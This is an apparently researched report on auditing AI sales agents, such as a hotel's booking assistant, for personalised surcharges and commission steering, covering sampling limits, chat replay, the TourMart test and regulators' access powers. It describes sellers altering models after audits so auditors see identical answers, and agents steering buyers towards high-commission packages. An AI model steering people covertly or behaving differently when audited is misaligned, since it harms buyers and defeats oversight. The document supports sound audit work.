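A system is a black box if an auditor can see only its inputs and outputs. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) proves a limit on what an auditor can establish about such systems. Suppose a hotel has 1,000 possible guest profiles and either overcharges each one or doesn't. Even if the auditor tests 999 profiles and finds no overcharging, the hotel could still be overcharging the last one, so the auditor can be certain only after testing all 1,000. If the hotel overcharges 20 profiles, a random sample of 100 has a 12% chance of missing all 20. It is harder to rule out overcharging by a real agent, because its answers to the same question can vary and the number of possible conversations is practically unlimited.

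Choosing the test buyers more cleverly may not help. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a company that can change its model after an audit, as long as the new model gives the same answers to the auditor's questions. The paper proves that if the model is flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing questions gives a better guarantee than random sampling. The proof covers yes-or-no decisions and differences between two groups, so it doesn't apply directly to a bargaining chat. But modern AI models are very flexible, and an open conversation gives a seller more room to vary its behaviour than a yes-or-no decision does.

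Srivastava's results explain why a large audit can still fail. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car that is tested with very little snow but whose owner lives where it snows constantly. An audit's accuracy depends on how often the rare case occurs in the tests, which can be far less often than in use. Suppose a £30 surcharge would apply to 10% of real guests but only 0.1% of test buyers. The true average overcharge is £3. Any method of estimating it from 100 chats has a worst-case average error of at least 68p. If the surcharge can't apply to test buyers at all, that minimum is 75p, however many chats the auditor runs.

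Asking the agent to explain its price doesn't get round these limits. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a remote service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their race and gives another reason. They prove that a single explanation can't rule out discrimination, because there is always an innocent rule that would have led to the same decision. Sending several people who differ only in race can expose the bouncer, and matched test buyers work the same way. The paper also finds that spotting contradictions between explanations usually takes many attempts.

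These proofs describe the worst case, in which the seller's rule could be anything. A real hotel wants to make money, so a surcharge is more likely to depend on wealth, urgency or loyalty than on a random list of profiles. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) argues that an auditor needs such expectations to detect manipulation, because they show which answers would be surprising. Economics can therefore greatly reduce the work of an audit by suggesting which guests to imitate, but the auditor may then miss a rule that nobody would have predicted.

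### Agents that change during or after the audit

Suppose the hotel's agent quotes guests £12 more when their organisers are paying, until an update halfway through the audit makes it treat everyone equally. The auditor would report a gap of £6, although the gap was never £6 at any point. Running the same few chats every day helps to show when something changed, so the auditor can analyse the two periods separately. But each period then has only half the chats, so a gap must be about 1.4 times as large for the auditor to have the same chance of detecting it.

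Findings can also go out of date within weeks. Groundwork Collaborative published its Instacart results in December 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported before Christmas that Instacart was ending the price tests. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* tried to reproduce earlier audits and often couldn't, despite about nine person-months of work over five months. It recommends repeating audits over time, which also helps to distinguish a change of policy from a change in what the site happens to be showing.

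Repeated rounds should be unannounced and on random dates. If the hotel personalises prices only in busy weeks that make up a quarter of the year, a test on one random day has a 25% chance of falling in a busy week. Testing on four random days raises the chance that at least one does to 68%, at up to four times the running cost.

### Memory, voice and personal agents

Some conversations are hard to reproduce from outside, such as those that draw on a commercial chatbot's long-term memory. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested this memory through logged-in websites because the APIs don't include it, and the researchers had to sign in to each account by hand. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) also relied on manual logins and needed separate software for each of six providers.

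Creating test accounts can be difficult. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) planned 1,120 accounts but ran only 826 because the others failed verification. If verification rejects one kind of buyer more often than another, the remaining accounts may no longer be comparable.

| What is hard to copy | Best remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of earlier chats | Keep logged-in accounts for months, and add real users | Staff time, lost accounts |
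| A phone call, where the agent hears age and accent | Have many speakers read the same script, with cues assigned at random | Speakers' pay, transcription, permission to record |
| Offers in private messages | Ask volunteers to share messages from the seller | Removing other people's personal data |
| A personal agent that knows its user's emails and purchases | Have volunteers run their own agent with and without access to those data | A large panel, strict privacy protection |

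Personal agents are the hardest of these, because an auditor can't give a test buyer ten years of somebody's emails. The auditor would also need to save what the personal agent sent, because its requests can affect the hotel's offer. Data donation can help: *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) studied ChatGPT's memory using data that users had requested under the GDPR and then shared. But such files are very personal, and they show only what one company holds about a user, so they may leave out the hotel's own guesses about her.

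### Legal risk for researchers

American researchers have long worried that using fake accounts could break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A recent ruling reduces that risk for some audits. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reports that on 4 August the federal appeals court for the western states lifted an order barring Perplexity's shopping assistant from Amazon accounts. The court held that the user, not the company that makes the assistant, accesses Amazon's computers. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), the court left its ruling in place in September.

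The ruling should help an auditor who gives volunteers a browser tool, because the volunteers are the ones using their accounts. It helps less if the auditor runs fake accounts, since the auditor is then the user. To win a civil claim under the act, a company must show at least $5,000 of losses within a year, which a small audit may not cause. But Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service, so a seller could close the accounts or sue for breach of contract. The case has gone back to the lower court and isn't over.

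*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) notes that researchers often hide that an account is fake to keep the results realistic. If real people have dealt with such accounts, the paper recommends getting an ethics review and telling those people afterwards. A hotel auditor should therefore inform any employee who took over a chat from the agent.

The best remedy is a law that protects good-faith audits that meet conditions such as making few requests and never completing a purchase. Sellers could fairly object that a competitor copying their prices looks much like a researcher. Registering audits with a regulator would solve this problem, but the regulator would have to keep the test accounts secret from the seller. Until such a law exists, researchers need legal advice and may avoid auditing the companies most likely to sue.

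### Limits that no outside audit can remove

Even with more volunteers and better laws, an outside audit could miss rare overcharging. If 150 random guests all get the normal price, and the auditor would have noticed any surcharge, the auditor can be 95% confident that the hotel overcharges fewer than about 2% of guests like them. For a chain with a million guests, that could still be nearly 20,000 people. A larger panel would lower this limit, but not to zero.

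An outside auditor can't see which data the hotel used, or whether someone told the agent to use them. New chats with the agent can't show what it quoted last year. Unless guests saved their conversations, only the hotel's records can show that.

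## Auditing with access to the seller's prompts, rules and logs

If the hotel's agent quoted Mira £160 last March, the hotel may still have the chat, the profile the agent had of her, the prompt it was using and the price its booking software returned. An inside auditor, who has access to these records, can look at what went into the quote, then change one input and rerun the chat.

### What to ask for

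| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts, with all past versions and their dates | The hotel gave the model a particular instruction | Whether the instruction changed any quotes |
| Pricing rules and code | A price depends on a particular fact about the buyer | What the model did with that price |
| Buyer data sent to the model | What the model knew about Mira | Whether the data affected its reply |
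| Commission and margin tables | Which rooms earned the operator most | Whether the agent favoured them |
| A/B test records | The hotel assigned prices at random | How it priced outside the test |
| Conversation logs, including requests to the pricing tool | What the agent told real guests | What another guest would have got |
| Final prices, fees and refunds | What guests paid | Why they paid it |

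Most of these records are much more useful together. Suppose a hotel's prompt tells its agent to "offer discounts only to guests who seem likely to leave", and the hotel says the model ignored this. If the hotel added that sentence on 3 March, the auditor can check the logs to see whether discounts changed that week, and for whom. The records can also clear a seller. If Instacart assigned its prices at random, as it said, an auditor could confirm this far better with the code that assigned them than with a few hundred volunteers.

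The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2024), sent to companies that sell pricing tools, is a good model for an auditor's request. The FTC told each company to list every data field its tools used, who supplied the field and what the tool did when the field was empty. How a tool handles empty fields also matters to outside auditors, because a new test account has mostly empty fields. The companies also had to supply design documents, describe how the tools had changed, and submit any study of the tools' effects on prices or sales. The FTC defined pricing to include coupons and special offers. It didn't ask for individual chats or quotes, so the hotel's auditor would have to add those.

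A seller could leave out damaging records. The FTC required an official to swear to each company's answers, and any company that used software to search for relevant documents had to provide random samples of what the software had excluded. The hotel's auditor can also pose as a customer in 50 chats before requesting the logs. If the hotel hands over only 46 of those chats, or if the wording differs from the auditor's screenshots, the logs are incomplete or altered.

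### Replaying a logged chat

A replay runs a recorded conversation again with one thing changed. To test whether Mira's profile affected her quote, the auditor would:

1. Choose logged chats at random, so that the hotel can't select the ones that suit it.
2. Restore the conditions of each chat, including the prompt, the model version and its settings, the rooms in stock, and the date and time.
3. Run each chat unchanged many times. If the hotel quoted Mira £160 and the replays never do, the restored system probably differs from the original.
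4. Replace Mira's profile with Tom's and keep everything else the same.
5. Run both versions many times in random order, on a copy of the system that can't make real bookings.
6. Compare the quotes, treating each logged chat as one unit, however many times it ran.

The auditor also has to decide how the pricing tool should respond during the replay. If the tool receives the new profile, the replay measures the combined effect of the pricing rules and the model. If it returns the price it originally gave Mira, the replay measures only what the model does with that price. Running both versions separates the two effects.

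In this invented example, Mira's profile contains expensive past bookings and Tom's contains cheap ones. The hotel's prompt includes the instruction "use your judgement about discounts". Mira asks for the price of a standard double room. The auditor replays her request 200 times in each version and averages the quotes.

| Version | Mira's profile | Tom's profile | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing tool receives the profile | £158 | £143 | £15 |
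| Pricing tool always returns Mira's price | £158 | £153 | £5 |
| Same, without the sentence about discounts | £160 | £160 | £0 |

The pricing tool returns £160 for Mira's profile and £150 for Tom's. The model then takes £20 off in 10% of the runs with Mira's profile and 35% of the runs with Tom's, which lowers the average prices by £2 and £7. A rule in the pricing tool therefore accounts for £10 of the £15 gap, and the model's discounts account for the other £5, with a margin of error of about £1.60. The hotel never told the model to favour guests like Tom, but the £5 gap appears only when the prompt lets the model decide on discounts. An auditor who had kept the tool's answer fixed throughout would have missed the £10 caused by the pricing rule, which is two thirds of the gap.

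These 200 runs cover only one chat, so ten runs each of 20 chats would say more about the hotel's other guests.

Replay becomes less reliable as a conversation gets longer, because the agent may ask new questions that Mira's logged answers don't fit. The auditor can avoid this by comparing only the first reply, but would then miss discounts that come later. The auditor can also restart from the logged conversation before each reply. Mira's messages then still fit, but her profile may have influenced the earlier replies in the log. A buyer with fixed bids is better for testing a whole negotiation.

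Changing the profile also doesn't change what Mira wrote. If she wrote that the organisers were paying, Tom's version includes that sentence too, so the auditor has to edit it in a separate test.

Old model versions are a harder problem. The hotel probably rents its model from another company, which may have retired the version that served Mira. A replay on the new model tests a different system, and the salary tests by Born and colleagues showed how differently models can treat people. The auditor also can't rely on the model to identify itself. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked ChatGPT which version it was, they couldn't verify its answer. The hotel's server logs should record which version the hotel requested. If that version is gone, the auditor may have to rely on the old logs and the pricing code.

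### TourMart

*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) describes a tool that a travel company could use to test its own assistant for steering towards high commissions. The tool keeps the traveller and the package the same and changes only the message. A language model told to maximise commission writes one version. The other is a plain template that states the package, its total price, the commission rate and any extras.

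A second language model plays the traveller. It reads each message and scores how well the package seems to fit, how far it trusts the message, how risky the purchase seems and how urgent it feels. A fixed formula then decides whether the traveller accepts:

(value − price) + message effect ≥ required gain

The message effect is a weighted sum of the four scores, multiplied by the traveller's budget and by a setting, λ, that controls how strongly messages influence the traveller. A second setting, κ, caps the effect at a share of the budget.

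Suppose a traveller has a budget of £1,000 and will buy a package only if it is worth at least £100 more to her than it costs. The package on offer is worth £70 more. With λ at 1, the sales message might add £39.50 to that difference, bringing it to £109.50, and she would accept. The plain message might add only £13.50, bringing it to £83.50, and she would refuse. With λ at 2, the sales message would add £79, but a κ of 5% would cap the addition at £50, which is 5% of her budget.

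Liu's main test used λ = 1 and κ = 5% on 143 pairs of messages. When Qwen 14B played the traveller, it accepted 56.64% of the time after the sales message and 48.95% after the plain one, a gap of 7.69 percentage points. It accepted only after the sales message in 12 pairs and only after the plain one in one pair. When a Llama model played the traveller, the gap was 3.50 points and not statistically significant, though in a later run with 270 pairs it was 2.96 points and significant. The cap never took effect at these settings. With λ = 3 and κ = 10%, the gap for Qwen rose to 10.49 points.

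Liu's test included only travellers who were already close to accepting or refusing, and it compared two messages about the same package. It therefore measured extra acceptances among those travellers, and would miss an assistant that steered people by choosing a different package. Liu suggests that a compliance report could describe the main result as about 7.7 extra steered recommendations per 100 sessions, which would be misleading for both reasons. The result also depends on the analysis. Liu kept only one run for some combinations of traveller and package, and keeping all the runs gives 409 pairs and a different gap in acceptances. Part of the gap may also arise because the plain message reveals the commission, which could put a traveller off.

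TourMart includes six checks on the model that writes the sales messages. Its output must be in a readable format and identify the package, and its messages must be of reasonable length, vary enough, rarely refuse or hedge, and rarely contain internal codes. The Qwen model that wrote the messages for the main test failed one check, because it refused or hedged in 55.9% of its messages. The limit was 20%, which Liu had raised from 10% after seeing Qwen's results. The 7.69 points may therefore be a poor guide to what a fluent sales agent would achieve. When a Llama model wrote the messages, it failed three checks, and its median message was six words long. An extra instruction about style fixed this, but Liu didn't repeat the steering test with the improved messages.

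Liu simulated the travellers and chose λ and κ without measuring how real people respond to sales messages. A company could get a smaller gap just by lowering λ, since the gap must be zero when λ is zero. A regulator would need to fix both values in advance or, better, replace the simulated travellers with volunteers. To detect personalised steering, the auditor would also have to compare the gap for wealthy travellers with the gap for poorer ones.

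### Who can demand access in the United States

Few sellers would volunteer their prompts and pricing rules, so an inside audit usually needs legal power to compel disclosure. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to answer detailed questions even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In July 2024, it sent such orders to eight companies, none of them retailers, for a study of "surveillance pricing". AdExchanger's *The FTC Orders Companies To Disclose Info On Surveillance Pricing* names them as Mastercard, JPMorgan Chase, Accenture, McKinsey and the software companies Revionics, Bloomreach, PROS and TASK Software.

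In January 2025, the FTC (2025) published its staff's early findings, which drew on documents from six of the eight companies. The six had at least 250 clients in total, including supermarkets, clothes shops and travel companies. Some of their tools set prices, some sorted customers into groups, and some changed which products a customer saw first. Several companies said their tools raised revenue by 2–5%. The staff also described how a pharmacy could withhold a promotion from regular customers because they would probably buy anyway.

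The pharmacy and the other examples in the findings are hypothetical. The FTC didn't say any named shop had done this, and it hadn't finished studying how the tools affected prices. Some of the companies denied that their tools set individual prices. The staff found that clients often supplied their own customer data, so a software company may be unable to show what happened to a particular shopper. After the FTC's August 2026 proposal, the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) noted that the full report on the study had still not appeared.

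The FTC's October 2026 orders could be more informative, because Walmart, Delta and the other recipients deal with buyers directly.

State attorneys general can also demand documents under their own consumer protection laws. In January 2026, California's attorney general began asking retailers, supermarkets and hotels how they use personal data to set prices. *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues, 2026) points out that many state laws refer to Section 5 of the FTC Act to decide what counts as unfair or deceptive, so the FTC's final policy could affect state cases too. It also advises retailers to map the customer data that feed into their prices, and this map would be one of the most useful documents for an investigator to request.

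### Access under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) provides three kinds of inside access to the largest online services. The European Commission can demand data and explanations of how their algorithms work. An independent firm must audit each service every year. Researchers can get internal data under Article 40(4) if a national regulator approves them and their project.

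These rules apply to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. New designations on 31 August brought the total to 28 (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026). ChatGPT, which was among them, must comply by January 2027.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, and OpenAI told PYMNTS that "ChatGPT search" is a search service (*ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*). But many conversations don't involve a web search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. It adds that OpenAI must include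 its advertising in the assessment and publish a database of its ads, which would help an auditor check for paid steering.

Researchers may find access hard to get. Goanta and Iamnitchi applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day applications opened, and were rejected the following February for failing five of the seven conditions (*If at first you don't succeed*, 2026). They hadn't adequately shown that they were independent of commercial interests or could keep the data secure, and some of their documents were in the wrong language. They conclude that an application is a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers and security staff. Access has since become possible in practice. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using it to study Google's AI Overviews.

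A pricing study would face extra difficulties. According to the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the data must be necessary for research into "systemic risks". These include risks to consumer protection, so researchers could argue that widespread hidden pricing qualifies, but a few odd quotes probably wouldn't. The law firm Matheson notes in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that the company can also ask for changes to the request, go to mediation or appeal. The act doesn't define "data", and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, finds that platforms interpret it narrowly, as ready-made sets of anonymous totals. Such data would be of little use to someone who needs to replay individual chats.

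Article 40(12) gives a wider group of researchers access to public data without this approval process. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that the Commission found X in breach of this rule and confirmed that platforms can't use their contracts to ban these researchers from collecting public data automatically. This would help researchers collect prices from a public page, but a quote in Mira's private chat is probably not public.

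### British powers

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can require any business, from a single hotel to a large platform, to provide information when it investigates a suspected breach of consumer law. Since April 2025, it can also decide for itself whether a business broke that law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The CMA can order companies with "strategic market status", such as Google and Apple, to carry out a test or demonstration, so it could require a replay from them but not from an ordinary hotel.

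The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, can demand documents and inspect how a company processes personal data. This is the more direct way to find out which facts about Mira reached the model.

Independent researchers in Britain have much weaker rights. Boutopoulou (2026) argues in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that they need more access to study online harms, partly because X and Meta have closed tools that researchers used. A 2025 law lets the government create such access for research into online safety, but this wouldn't cover a hotel's pricing rules.

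### Which sales agents these powers cover

The DSA's strictest rules do not cover many retailers' agents. A hotel that sells only its own rooms is generally neither an online platform nor a search engine, whatever its size. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists Booking.com, Zalando, Temu, Shein and AliExpress among the services designated under these rules. Smaller platforms have fewer duties, which national authorities enforce.

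| Agent | Demand from a consumer regulator | DSA audit and approved researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel's own agent | Yes | No |
| Walmart's Sparky, on Walmart's site | Yes, in the United States | No |
| Assistant on Booking.com | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT | Yes | Search, from January 2027; the rest is unclear |

Where the DSA doesn't apply, EU countries' consumer and data protection authorities can still demand records from a hotel. The main gap is that independent researchers generally have no right to see the prompts or logs of an ordinary shop in the EU, Britain or the United States. They have to persuade a regulator to investigate or the seller to cooperate.

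### Objections to compulsory access

A regulator can inspect a seller's pricing rules without publishing them. Sellers object that the rules are trade secrets, and this concern is serious because rivals could copy published rules or use them to predict one another's prices and avoid competing. Where needed to protect such secrets, the FTC releases information from its 6(b) studies only in aggregated or anonymous form. In its 2024 order, it also promised companies ten days' notice before disclosing most documents marked confidential.

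This protection means the public learns much less. The FTC blacked out the documents behind its January 2025 findings, so nobody outside the agency could check the claims. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected to publishing early impressions and hypothetical examples, arguing that companies might cooperate less if they feared damaging leaks before they could give their side. Replay is a reasonable compromise because an auditor could run it on the hotel's own computers and publish the gap between Mira's and Tom's quotes without revealing the code.

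Privacy is a stronger objection, because chat logs can contain details of illnesses, debts and funerals, and the guests never agreed to an audit. The auditor can reduce the risk by taking a small random sample, working on a secure system and removing names and contact details. In its order, the FTC told companies not to send sensitive personal data before discussing it with its staff. However, removing too much would ruin the test, because the auditor can't find out whether a sentence about who is paying mattered if someone has deleted it. Names can be cues too, so it is better to replace each one with a name that suggests the same sex and ethnicity than to delete it.

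A third objection is that, under the DSA, the company chooses and pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. To limit this, the act bans fees that depend on the result and requires a change of auditor after ten years. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for the second year in a row, even though Pornhub was its client. But Pornhub still refused to introduce age checks across its site, so an honest audit may change little unless a regulator acts on it.

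Similar problems would arise if the hotel hired a firm to test its sales agent. The firm might choose mild settings for a tool like TourMart or replay only short chats, and the hotel could replace the firm if the results were embarrassing. The regulator could prevent most of these problems by choosing the auditor, setting the tests and collecting the fee from the hotel.
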